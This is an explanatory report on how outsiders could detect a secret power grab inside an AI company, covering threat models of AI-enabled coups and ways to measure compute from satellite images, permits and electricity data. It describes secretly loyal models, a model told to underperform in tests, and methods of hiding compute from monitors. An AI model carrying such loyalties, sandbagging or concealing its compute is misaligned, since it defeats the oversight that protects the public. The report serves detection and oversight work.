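# What Outsiders Could See of a Covert Power Grab Inside an AI Company

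## What a covert power grab would need, and which needs leave traces

A covert power grab is a secret attempt by a small group inside an AI company to use the company's AI systems to gain illegitimate control over the state or society. Ordinary coups need officers to pass on orders, soldiers to follow them, and officials to keep turning up for work, so a plotter must win over many people, any of whom may talk. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, now build AI systems that do a growing share of skilled work. If such systems could replace the people a plotter needs, fewer people could inform on the plot, and outsiders would depend more on physical and commercial evidence, such as buildings, power lines, invoices, job advertisements, and the products a company sells or holds back.

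### The threat model

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute for AI strategy. They focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and name three risk factors.

One thing a covert power grab would need is a workforce of AI systems that obeys a few leaders. A system trained to obey might carry out an order that human staff could refuse or report. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, management overrules engineers who want an AI system to have ethical limits as well as legal ones, and the company then replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. An instruction to tamper with the next model may break no law, so the system complies.

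Such tampering could produce the second risk factor, a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one person or group. Systems with a secret loyalty could build it into their successors, until a later system ends up in a ministry or an army. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models that researchers trained to have a secret loyalty, at three sizes. Auditors who could only question the models and read the answers did better once they knew whom a model served, but their detection rate stayed low. Checks of the training data reliably found the planted examples, but outsiders cannot run these checks because the training data stays inside the company.

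The third factor is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities. Executives could demand unmonitored use of the best model in the name of productivity, steer extra computing power to their own projects, and tell a secretly loyal model to underperform in tests so that nobody else learns how good it is. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson pointed out that a company has exclusive access by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene heavily in development to get it.

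Conversion is the step that turns an advantage in AI into actual power over institutions, money or force. For example, a company could sell a secretly loyal system to an army and later give that system orders. Forethought describes four military routes. Three of them (a command structure that favors one person, secret loyalties, and hacking) work only if the state's armed forces already rely on autonomous systems. In the fourth, the group quickly and secretly builds up its own weapons. Today that would take many people a long time, which would make it conspicuous, but Forethought worries that AI able to do both the design and the manufacturing would remove the need for those people.

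### Why it could begin before any product

A company has a model before its customers do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use exclusively within the organization that developed it. In the study's clearest example, which is old but well documented, OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it. For studying power grabs, it is more useful to define the term loosely, as any use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public also has the model.

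Stix and colleagues expect the gap to widen for two commercial reasons. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may earn more by speeding up the company's own research than by serving customers, and keeping it private prevents rivals from examining it. To outsiders, a company that holds back its best model for profit or safety looks much like one whose leaders are planning a power grab.

One of the same study's two main risk scenarios is an undetected accumulation of power. In it, an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted use of the next model and begin to pursue their own goals, whether by plan or through a drift that starts innocently. The model does work that would otherwise require subordinates and leave a paper trail. Meanwhile, the company's models improve through better software, without the new hardware that has so far alerted outsiders to progress.

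Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed of this with a short calculation. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer can reach the same performance a year later with a third of the computing power. If internal AI raises that factor from three to nine, efficiency after *t* years is 9^*t* times the starting level instead of 3^*t*. Since 9^*t* = 3 when *t* = 0.5, a year's progress takes six months. The speed-up is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't show whether research at that pace would soon require more chips for experiments. If it did, outsiders could again notice the extra hardware. Their conclusion that such a concentration of power could be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside" therefore depends on software progress continuing on a fixed stock of machines, and on the company keeping its results secret.

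### What crosses the company's boundary

A covert power grab would need computing power, electricity, goods, money, people, a model that others lack, and access to institutions or force. A company can meet part of each need internally, but the rest involves the outside world.

| Need | What crosses the boundary | What can stay inside |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip orders, leases, new buildings | New tasks for chips already running |
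| Electricity | Grid connections, generators, total consumption | Which task the power serves |
| Goods | Deliveries, customs entries, permits | Use of existing stock and equipment |
| Money | Financial filings, loans, payments to suppliers | Budgets that move between teams |
| People | Job postings, arrivals, departures | Work that AI systems take over from staff |
| Exclusive models | Late releases, narrower access for customers | Private use, concealed abilities |
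| Route to institutions or force | Government contracts, lobbying records, factories | Strategy, and the planting of hidden loyalties |

Outsiders see only part of what the middle column lists. A grid operator may know how much power a site uses each minute but publish nothing, and a supplier may know what it delivered but not why. A secret loyalty leaves the company inside a product that thousands of people can examine, but they may not find it.

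Everything else in the table supports computing power or depends on it. Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of specialized AI chips to train and run models. Running a trained model is called inference, whether the model is summarizing a contract for a customer or looking for flaws in the company's own software. R&D compute is the compute a company uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers.

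Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by that of an H100, so 50,000 chips with twice the H100's peak count as 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e when the tool launched. The unit measures capacity, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one, and a total in H100e doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

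Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that developers use from the compute they own, because many chips belong to a cloud provider or another company. A plotter who rents chips needs a contract with their owner, but that owner is also one more company whose books are closed to outside analysts.

### New capacity and diversion

A group that wants compute for a secret purpose can build new capacity or divert what the company already has. Most of what outsiders might detect depends on which it chooses.

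Adding computing capacity is slow, physical work. Someone has to find land, order chips and transformers, obtain permits, pour concrete and connect the site to a power supply, and each step involves outsiders. The same is true of building factories and weapons. Satellites can track such work from start to finish, with precision that depends on the building and the method.

Diversion means secretly moving compute the company already has to an undeclared purpose. If the chief executive of a hypothetical company that uses one million H100e assigns 2 percent of them to a private project, the plot gets 20,000 H100e without the company buying or building anything. The company's electricity use may barely change, since the chips were already running. The diversion would mean slightly slower service for customers or a longer wait for some research team's results. But companies reassign chips all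 the time, and a 2 percent change would be hard to distinguish from the effects of a busy week.

The group may not even need to train a model. It could run the company's best one, which was already trained more or less openly for commercial reasons. The group would then need extra computing power only for inference, which it can start, stop and spread over many sites. Forethought expects that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of an AI system as efficient as the human brain. If so, a small fraction of those copies could do the work of a very large staff.

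People inside the company could notice chips being diverted, because logs record who runs what and colleagues ask why their jobs are waiting. Yet *AI Integrity*, a 2026 study of hidden tampering with models, explains that these checks are weakest against senior leaders, because they can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal review. The study is about secret loyalties, but the same powers would help an executive who wanted to divert chips.

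The two methods can also follow one another. In another Forethought scenario, a company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots for civilian markets, all in plain view. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make drones for an attack on the state. Outsiders could have mapped every factory in advance, but the purpose changed only after the capacity had been built.

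### Signatures, exposure and leaks

A signature is a trace of an activity that outsiders can observe without an insider telling them about it. Examples include a new substation beside a data center and an unexplained cut in how much service customers can buy, though both have many possible innocent causes.

Exposure is the moment when outsiders able to act have evidence strong enough to act on. It may never come, and it matters only if it leaves time to stop the conversion. Exposure would occur when a court has enough evidence to order an inspection, but not when an analyst posts a puzzling satellite image. Detection lag is the time between the first trace and exposure. If a permit application appears in January and the court has its evidence in October, the lag is nine months. The lag doesn't include the time before the first trace, and a diversion can run for a long time without leaving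 one.

"Without a leak" means without whistleblowers, stolen documents or anonymous sources. That leaves open-source analysis, which uses only public or purchasable material, such as company filings, official statements, building permits, satellite images, measurements taken from outside a site's fence, and the behavior of products anyone can use.

A news story from November 2026 contains both kinds of evidence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people there are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This is a leak, because it comes from more than two dozen unnamed sources. The story also mentions that an Anthropic mathematician had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, made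 with an unreleased version of Claude. The proof is a signature, because anyone could infer from it that the company had a stronger model than it sold, without an insider breaking a confidence. But Anthropic chose to show the proof, and a group with something to hide presumably would not.

This analysis leaves out leaks because the threat model is about a company that has replaced the employees who could leak, and what outsiders could see for themselves matters most when nobody inside is left to tell them. A leak could still well be the most likely way for a plot to come out. Davidson, in the AXRP interview, thought that if a company asked its staff to keep quiet about a coup, the request would backfire, and Forethought recommends whistleblower protection as a failsafe.

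### The case for skepticism

No such plot at an AI company has come to light. Forethought's scenarios, published in April 2025, are hypothetical, and it said all three risk factors depended on AI much more capable than any that existed then. Capabilities have since advanced a great deal, but even the internal models Mills describes do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

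Davidson offers some of the better arguments against a company coup. A secret loyalty might pass every test at release and still come to light five years later, when somebody tries a new method on stored copies of the model. Records of the training data might also survive. Armed forces will probably use hundreds of specialized systems rather than copies of one chatbot, and contractors and security officers will review the designs, so planting control in all of them may be too hard. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 percent, a number he called "very made up." That estimate includes seizures of power by a president, which would happen largely in public view.

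The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for an old crime, because the necessary systems are so new. Without known cases, nobody can calculate how often outside analysts would catch a plot, and all evidence on detection comes from activities that resemble one in some respect. Some of the closest evidence comes from work on AI systems that escape human control. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) drew on 14 expert interviews and listed 12 kinds of observable trace. They rated procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings as highly feasible to monitor but only of medium value for detection. They judged that open sources can complement closed ones but cannot, on their own, detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They could not validate their methods because no incident had been confirmed.

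Their most trusted infrastructure signal is network traffic from an AI agent to the few providers that run advanced models. It would work poorly for detecting a plot inside a leading AI company, because the company is itself such a provider. Its executives could query a model on the company's own machines without any request leaving its network.

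## Data centers seen from satellites and drones

A group that wanted more computing power than its company already has would need somewhere to put the chips, and a big data center is hard to overlook. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, where satellites and drones can photograph it. Epoch AI counts this equipment at large AI sites around the world and estimates how much computing hardware it could cool. It publishes its estimates and method, so outsiders can see where the method goes wrong.

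### Finding a site

The first clue to a data center's location rarely comes from satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's researchers start from company announcements, news, social media posts and other people's databases, and turn to images once they know roughly where to look. For example, they learned from the press that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. In images of the county, they spotted a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also found some Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

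Analysts distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory by looking for three features together. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along its sides. The third feature is a nearby substation, which in the United States tends to look like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. In China, substations are often inside buildings, so only the cables show.

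Permits provide much of the information that images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and capacity of its generators. Their total capacity is a rough guide to the site's peak demand, although the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than their peak demand. Permits can also reveal an expansion before there is anything to photograph. For example, a notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment proposes to allow 24 more cooling towers and more than 70 emergency generators at a site in Omaha.

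But someone searching the permits for the name of Google, which owns the chips at that site, could easily miss the site. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Westwood Solutions LLC* notice lists Westwood Solutions as the permit holder. An unfamiliar name on a permit is no sign of a plot, since a developer may just want to keep its plans from competitors or landowners.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

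Once analysts have found the building, they estimate its IT power, which is the electric power that the computing equipment draws, without cooling and other overhead. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained the choice of cooling as a starting point in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*: it leads to an estimate of power, and power leads to estimates of compute and cost. The formula is short:

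IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Analysts count the cooling units in the image and estimate the capacity of each with a statistical model that Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model relates capacity to the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. The cooling overhead is somewhat above 1 because the cooling must also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels ten meters wide, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

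Epoch AI's worked example is the Omaha site. A close-up of one building shows 7 cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the published caption gives the model's output as 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI checks this against a permit document, which states that the towers can circulate 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one "ton" of cooling, and a cooling-tower ton equals 4,396 watts. So the permit implies:

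144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. But the draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) gives 144,480 gallons as the total for 14 towers in two buildings, not for the 7 towers in the picture. Seven towers would account for about 106 MW of cooling. Either the model overestimated one building by a factor of two, or its output covers both buildings and the caption is wrong. The second is more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, which fits 106 MW of cooling far better than 210 MW. The implied overhead of about 1.3 is still somewhat high for a Google site, so the estimate may include some spare cooling.

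Judging by the specifications, a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the model's predictions fell between 77 and 118 percent of it. This test favors the model, because the team had tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI estimates more broadly that 80 percent of IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

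An error of a factor of 1.4 can amount to hundreds of megawatts at the largest sites. Epoch AI puts the Amazon data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at 1,037 MW. With that margin of error, the true value could be anywhere from about 740 to 1,450 MW, so a company could understate such a site's power by a fifth without contradicting the estimate. Analysts can detect changes more easily than they can estimate totals. If a new row of chillers appears between two images, they can count the additions even if they are unsure how much each chiller can cool.

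In the worst published error, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers. The two need different models, and Epoch's estimate came out at 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The team caught the mistake because the result was absurd, but a misidentification that produced a believable number would be harder to notice. The method also can't handle some buildings at all. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips.

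For these reasons, analysts try to measure the same thing in several ways. Epoch AI had six estimates of total power for Stargate Abilene, a large OpenAI site in Texas, from sources that included the cooling equipment, the chips and direct reports. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and the team settled on 147 MW.

The last step, converting megawatts to compute, adds another guess, about which chips the building holds. Epoch AI divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. If a hypothetical chip draws 1 kW and the rest of the equipment raises that to 1.74 kW, a building with 87 MW of IT power holds 50,000 chips. Analysts usually infer the chip type from what the owner was buying a few months before the building opened, and the compute estimate depends heavily on it. On Epoch AI's page for Omaha, the first three buildings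 have the same estimated IT power, but the first counts for 40,000 H100e, the second for 48,000 and the third for 111,000, because newer chips do more work per watt.

### How much of the world the map covers

Epoch AI launched its public map in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 15 percent of the compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. A year later the map had 96 sites. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the map covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

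Most of the data centers that Epoch AI doesn't list are probably not hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and generally leaves out those that began operating before 2024. It also expects to miss many sites below 100 MW, which attract less news, and it has less information about sites in places that don't publish permits. An analyst who found an unlisted data center would therefore have little reason to suspect that it was being kept secret.

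The biggest projects take long enough to build that analysts have time to study them. Sites in the Epoch AI launch data took from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections, to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power. A group that needed a new site on that scale would have to keep its purpose secret for at least a year while the site itself was visible from above.

### What images showed that companies did not

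In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists, a research organization known for its work on nuclear weapons, compares satellite images of two sites with public statements about them. One is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced on October 15, 2024 that construction had begun. An image from the previous day supports this, showing disturbed ground inside a marked perimeter.

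Khazna next announced, on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations. The metal framework was only nearing completion in August, though according to the report, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." The schedule also slipped. Khazna had first promised a working site by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

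The other case is Colossus, the data center that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published an image marking two substations, one with 8 MW of capacity and a planned one with 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation about as large as the second, from which the report inferred another 150 MW. The inference was about right, but it was hardly a prediction, because the utility had announced the extra 150 MW in May 2025 and the image dates from October.

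The more revealing pictures of Colossus came from an airplane sent up by critics of the project. They showed 35 gas turbines, although according to the report xAI had permits for only 15. xAI began to remove turbines after the public complained, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. This is the closest either case came to exposure, because the photographs showed more turbines than a specific legal limit allowed, and people could act on that. There is no comparable limit on how much of a company's compute its executives may use in private.

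Khazna exaggerated its progress, as a company seeking customers might. A company with a secret project would instead want to build more than it announced. Comparing images with the company's statements could reveal that too, but only if someone already knew where to look.

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute because they make it hard to determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Federation of American Scientists author agrees that images cannot show chips, but replies that they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Both positions have held up fairly well. Epoch AI's results show that outsiders can often estimate power capacity to within a few tens of percent, but the Omaha figures show that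 they still largely have to infer the number and type of chips.

### Telling whether a site is running

A building that looks finished from above may be full of chips or empty. In March 2026, buildings 5 to 8 at Abilene had roofs and the substation looked complete, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) page listed the buildings as not yet confirmed operational because work inside continued.

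Ordinary satellite images sometimes contain signs that a data center is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* page treats colored streaks on the cooling fans, along with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are in use. The streaks appear because the satellite records different colors at slightly different moments, and a spinning blade moves in between. Without such signs, analysts judge by how finished a building looks. Epoch AI estimated that the second building in Omaha had started up by November 2024, eight months after its roof was complete, but recorded being "confident" of this only in April 2025.

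Thermal cameras give more direct evidence because they record heat instead of reflected sunlight. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) describes images with 3.5-meter pixels that can show which chillers and substation units are under load. An analyst could see that only part of a supposedly finished campus was working, or that a site had started up before its owner announced it. SatVu sells these images to investors, so it has a commercial interest in promoting them, and its example is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the picture came from an earlier satellite whose camera later failed. SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on March 30, 2026.

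Drones can carry thermal cameras too, and get much closer. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone footage to determine whether a site is running and what equipment it has. The analytics company SynMax used a thermal drone at Abilene to look for warm heat exchangers, which it considers a sign that a building is running AI workloads and doesn't just have power. However, a drone operator has to get near the site, and someone needs a reason to fly there.

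Satellite and drone images cannot yet measure a data center's power use as precisely as a meter could. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, with the rest lost to idle time and maintenance. A thermal image might show a building going from cold to warm, but a modest rise in use on a hot afternoon would be much harder to detect.

### How small a site can be

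Cooling equipment makes a data center recognizable from above, but it looks more ordinary at smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates what sites of different sizes would look like, for the related problem of finding undeclared chips under an international AI agreement.

| Site | Power | Typical cooling | What looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of that size |
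| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | A great many commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but its row of cooling towers makes it stand out. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 1 MW data center has no such towers, and a site with computing power equivalent to 100 H100 GPUs fits inside a shipping container.

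Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes sharply harder below that. They acknowledge that this threshold comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and none below. The threshold may also be too low for searches that start without a known location. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centers that way, because many of them look too generic.

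The threshold in megawatts will probably stay accurate longer than the one in H100e, because the amount of cooling equipment depends on heat, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building in Omaha will add about 400,000 H100e with 79 MW of IT power in 2028, or roughly 5,000 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, a 10 MW site would hold 50,000 H100e. The 20,000 H100e that a chief executive diverted in the earlier example would need only 4 MW, and a separate building for them might look much like a hospital.

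These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think that outsiders cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, but that the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They also propose a rough ceiling of about a million chips for the largest hidden cluster, because they think that is how many chips would remain without a traceable owner. That ceiling makes sense for a state that buys chips in secret, but it doesn't help much against diversion, which uses chips whose owner is known.

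An extreme form of concealment would be to put the computers under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered an underwater cluster with the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*. Power and cooling seemed manageable. Maintenance was the main difficulty, because large training runs need constant repairs and a cable is hard to replace inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

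Once running, such a cluster would be very hard to see. Optical and radar satellites cannot detect it directly, and in most coastal waters its heat would disperse before it noticeably warmed the surface. Construction would be more visible. Only a limited number of shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Repair visits would leave further traces. Teague and colleagues judge that only a well-resourced state could overcome these obstacles, and that hidden sites on land are a likelier route. An underwater cluster is even less plausible for a few executives who have to keep the secret from their own company, because of the number of shipyards, crews and contractors involved.

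### Who supplies the images

Independent analysts depend on a few suppliers. Epoch AI gets its sharpest images from vendors such as Vantor, an American company formerly called Maxar, and Airbus, the European aerospace group. Planet Labs, in San Francisco, has more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the earth's land once a day. Google Earth is free and widely used, but it belongs to Google, one of the companies analysts would want to watch.

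Suppliers sometimes withhold images. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Planet delayed new pictures of the Gulf region by four days and then by two weeks. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reported that Vantor was also delaying or blocking images of the Middle East. Shakil (2026) reported that in April Planet began to withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely at the US government's request. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery. The initial delays covered the Gulf states, so they would have affected anyone who relied on Planet to follow construction in Ajman.

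Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) explains that American satellite operators need a federal license, which allows the government to order them to withhold images for national security reasons. The government has never formally used this power, but in 2026 a request was enough to get images withheld. In 2025, it temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to unclassified satellite images that the US had bought.

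None of these restrictions was about AI, but a group with allies in government might be able to arrange one, and a war could create one by chance. Such a restriction would probably be incomplete. During the 2026 blackout, journalists used images from Airbus, the free European satellites, and vendors in Asia and South America to document damage at American bases that officials had not acknowledged.

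### Who uses the chips

Images, however many there are, show only the outside of a building. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because rental terms are often secret. At the Omaha site, it can count the cooling towers and tell when the roofs were built, but it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)." Diverting some of the site's chips to a private project would change nothing in the photographs and little or nothing in the heat the site gives off.

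## Electricity use and on-site power

An electricity meter directly measures a site's power use, which satellite analysts have to estimate from cooling fans. A full meter record would show how large the load is, how steady it is through the day, and when it changes. Few people have such a record, and they rarely publish it.

### From chips to megawatts

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, works out how much electricity AI chips need in practice. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but its server also powers processors, memory and fans. A server with eight H100s has a rating of 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip, and real jobs run at about 80 percent of that, or 1 kW per chip. This gives two common rules of thumb:

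10,000 chips × 1 kW = 10 MW (typical use)

100,000 chips × 1.28 kW = 128 MW (full rating)

Koopmanschap and Barten use the first figure. The second is close to the 130 MW given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Parshall assumes that cooling adds another 60 percent, so the main meter of a site with 10,000 busy H100s would read about 16 MW. Like a satellite estimate, a meter reading gives the amount of compute only if the analyst also knows the type of chip.

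### Who can read the meter

The public mostly sees electricity use as totals for large areas. The US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand for whole regions of the grid, usually within a day. In a region that draws 50,000 MW, a new site with 100,000 H100s would add about a quarter of one percent, which is easy to miss among the changes in demand caused by weather.

Documents about individual projects are more useful. Epoch AI's sources include a 2024 report on new loads by MISO, a grid operator in the central United States. Air permits for gas turbines often include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. But local governments differ in what they put online, and requests for grid connections are not published on a common schedule.

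Utilities know much more about each customer. About 85 percent of commercial meters in the United States record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, and some utilities already search such data for hidden loads. Parshall reports that Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of customers whose average load exceeded 3.8 kW, because they might be growing cannabis. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year from the utility, BC Hydro, by the early 2010s. BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the total on customers' meters and looked for thieves where the two differed. It cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each illegal site drew 20 to 40 kW, about as much as 16 H100s with their cooling.

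These searches worked because the growers stole power or used far more than a house normally does. A data center's operator pays for its electricity, and everyone expects a data center to use a lot.

| Observer | Evidence | Time resolution | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Regional demand | One hour | Usually within a day |
| Public | Output of individual power plants | One month | Weeks to months |
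| Public | Connection requests, air permits | One document per project | Irregular; can come before construction or after start-up |
| Utility | Customer meters | 15 minutes to one hour | Short for the utility; rarely public |
| Grid operator | Fast sensors on the network | Many readings a second | Short for the operator; public only in occasional studies |
| Someone nearby | Heat, noise, vibration | Continuous, or one flight | Depends on when someone decides to look |

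Sensors near a site can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibrations from fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten see these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion about a known site, since nobody can put them beside every large building in the country.

Parshall also considers someone who splits a large training run across clusters of 16 chips and hides each cluster behind the meter of an ordinary business. A run of 10^26 operations over two years would take about 131 clusters, and roughly 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide one. An inspector who visits *n* sites at random has a probability of about (1 − 131/235,000)^*n* of missing every cluster. This falls to 5 percent at about 5,400 visits over the two years, or 2,700 a year, which is less than a tenth of the federal workplace safety agency's annual inspections.

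The result is encouraging for an international treaty with inspectors, but it has little bearing on a plot inside an AI company. Parshall excludes declared data centers, assuming that inspectors already check what happens in them. But no such inspectors exist, and a company's own data centers are the obvious place for its executives to run a secret project.

### Other loads that run day and night

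Facilities without AI chips can also draw a large, steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a federal count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, including single sites of up to 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also run around the clock.

A steady load is more informative in smaller buildings. Most businesses close at night, so their average load is about half their peak. Parshall looked at 796 metered buildings with an average load above 50 kW, and the average typically exceeded 90 percent of the monthly peak in only 6 of them. A secret cluster in an office block might therefore stand out to the utility, while one in a smelter would not.

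AI data centers don't always draw steady power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the engineering literature, finds that training looks like a fairly constant industrial load when measured by the hour. Inference for customers varies more with the time of day. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that when millions of people open the same AI assistant at the start of the workday, the machines serving them ramp up together.

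### The rhythm of a training run

Training has a more distinctive pattern over seconds. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs in which the swings repeated at intervals of one second to tens of seconds. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, the swings reached tens of megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) predicts smaller fluctuations from inference, which may involve smaller groups of synchronized servers.

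These swings also reach the grid outside the data center. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) notes that by 2025, grid monitoring reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near one cycle per second. At Dominion, a utility that serves the many data centers of northern Virginia, a year of readings from fast grid sensors showed a cycle that repeated every 2.5 seconds. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) attributes this cycle to computing work, though it was at first mistaken for a fault in the grid's stability. The sensors also recorded a much faster oscillation that lasted about two hours. The owner of a data center confirmed that its backup power equipment was the cause, so an unusual oscillation on the grid may have nothing to do with what the chips are computing.

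*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether an outsider could use the rhythm to tell training from inference. In its scenario, an inspector installs a tamper-proof meter where power enters a data center. Software then looks for a swing in power draw that repeats between 0.3 and 1.7 times a second and persists even if its frequency drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases where the site was mainly running inference.

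The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. A utility meter that records every 15 minutes is 1,800 times too slow, and public hourly figures are even slower.

An operator could try to hide the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each step. The most effective version concealed training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs. In small-scale tests, the operator also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model this way.

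Batteries might be a cheaper way to hide the signal. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that enough energy storage between the chips and the meter would erase it, but they did not model this. Companies also have ordinary reasons to install batteries. xAI has 150 MW at its first Memphis data center for outages and peak demand, according to the Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months*.

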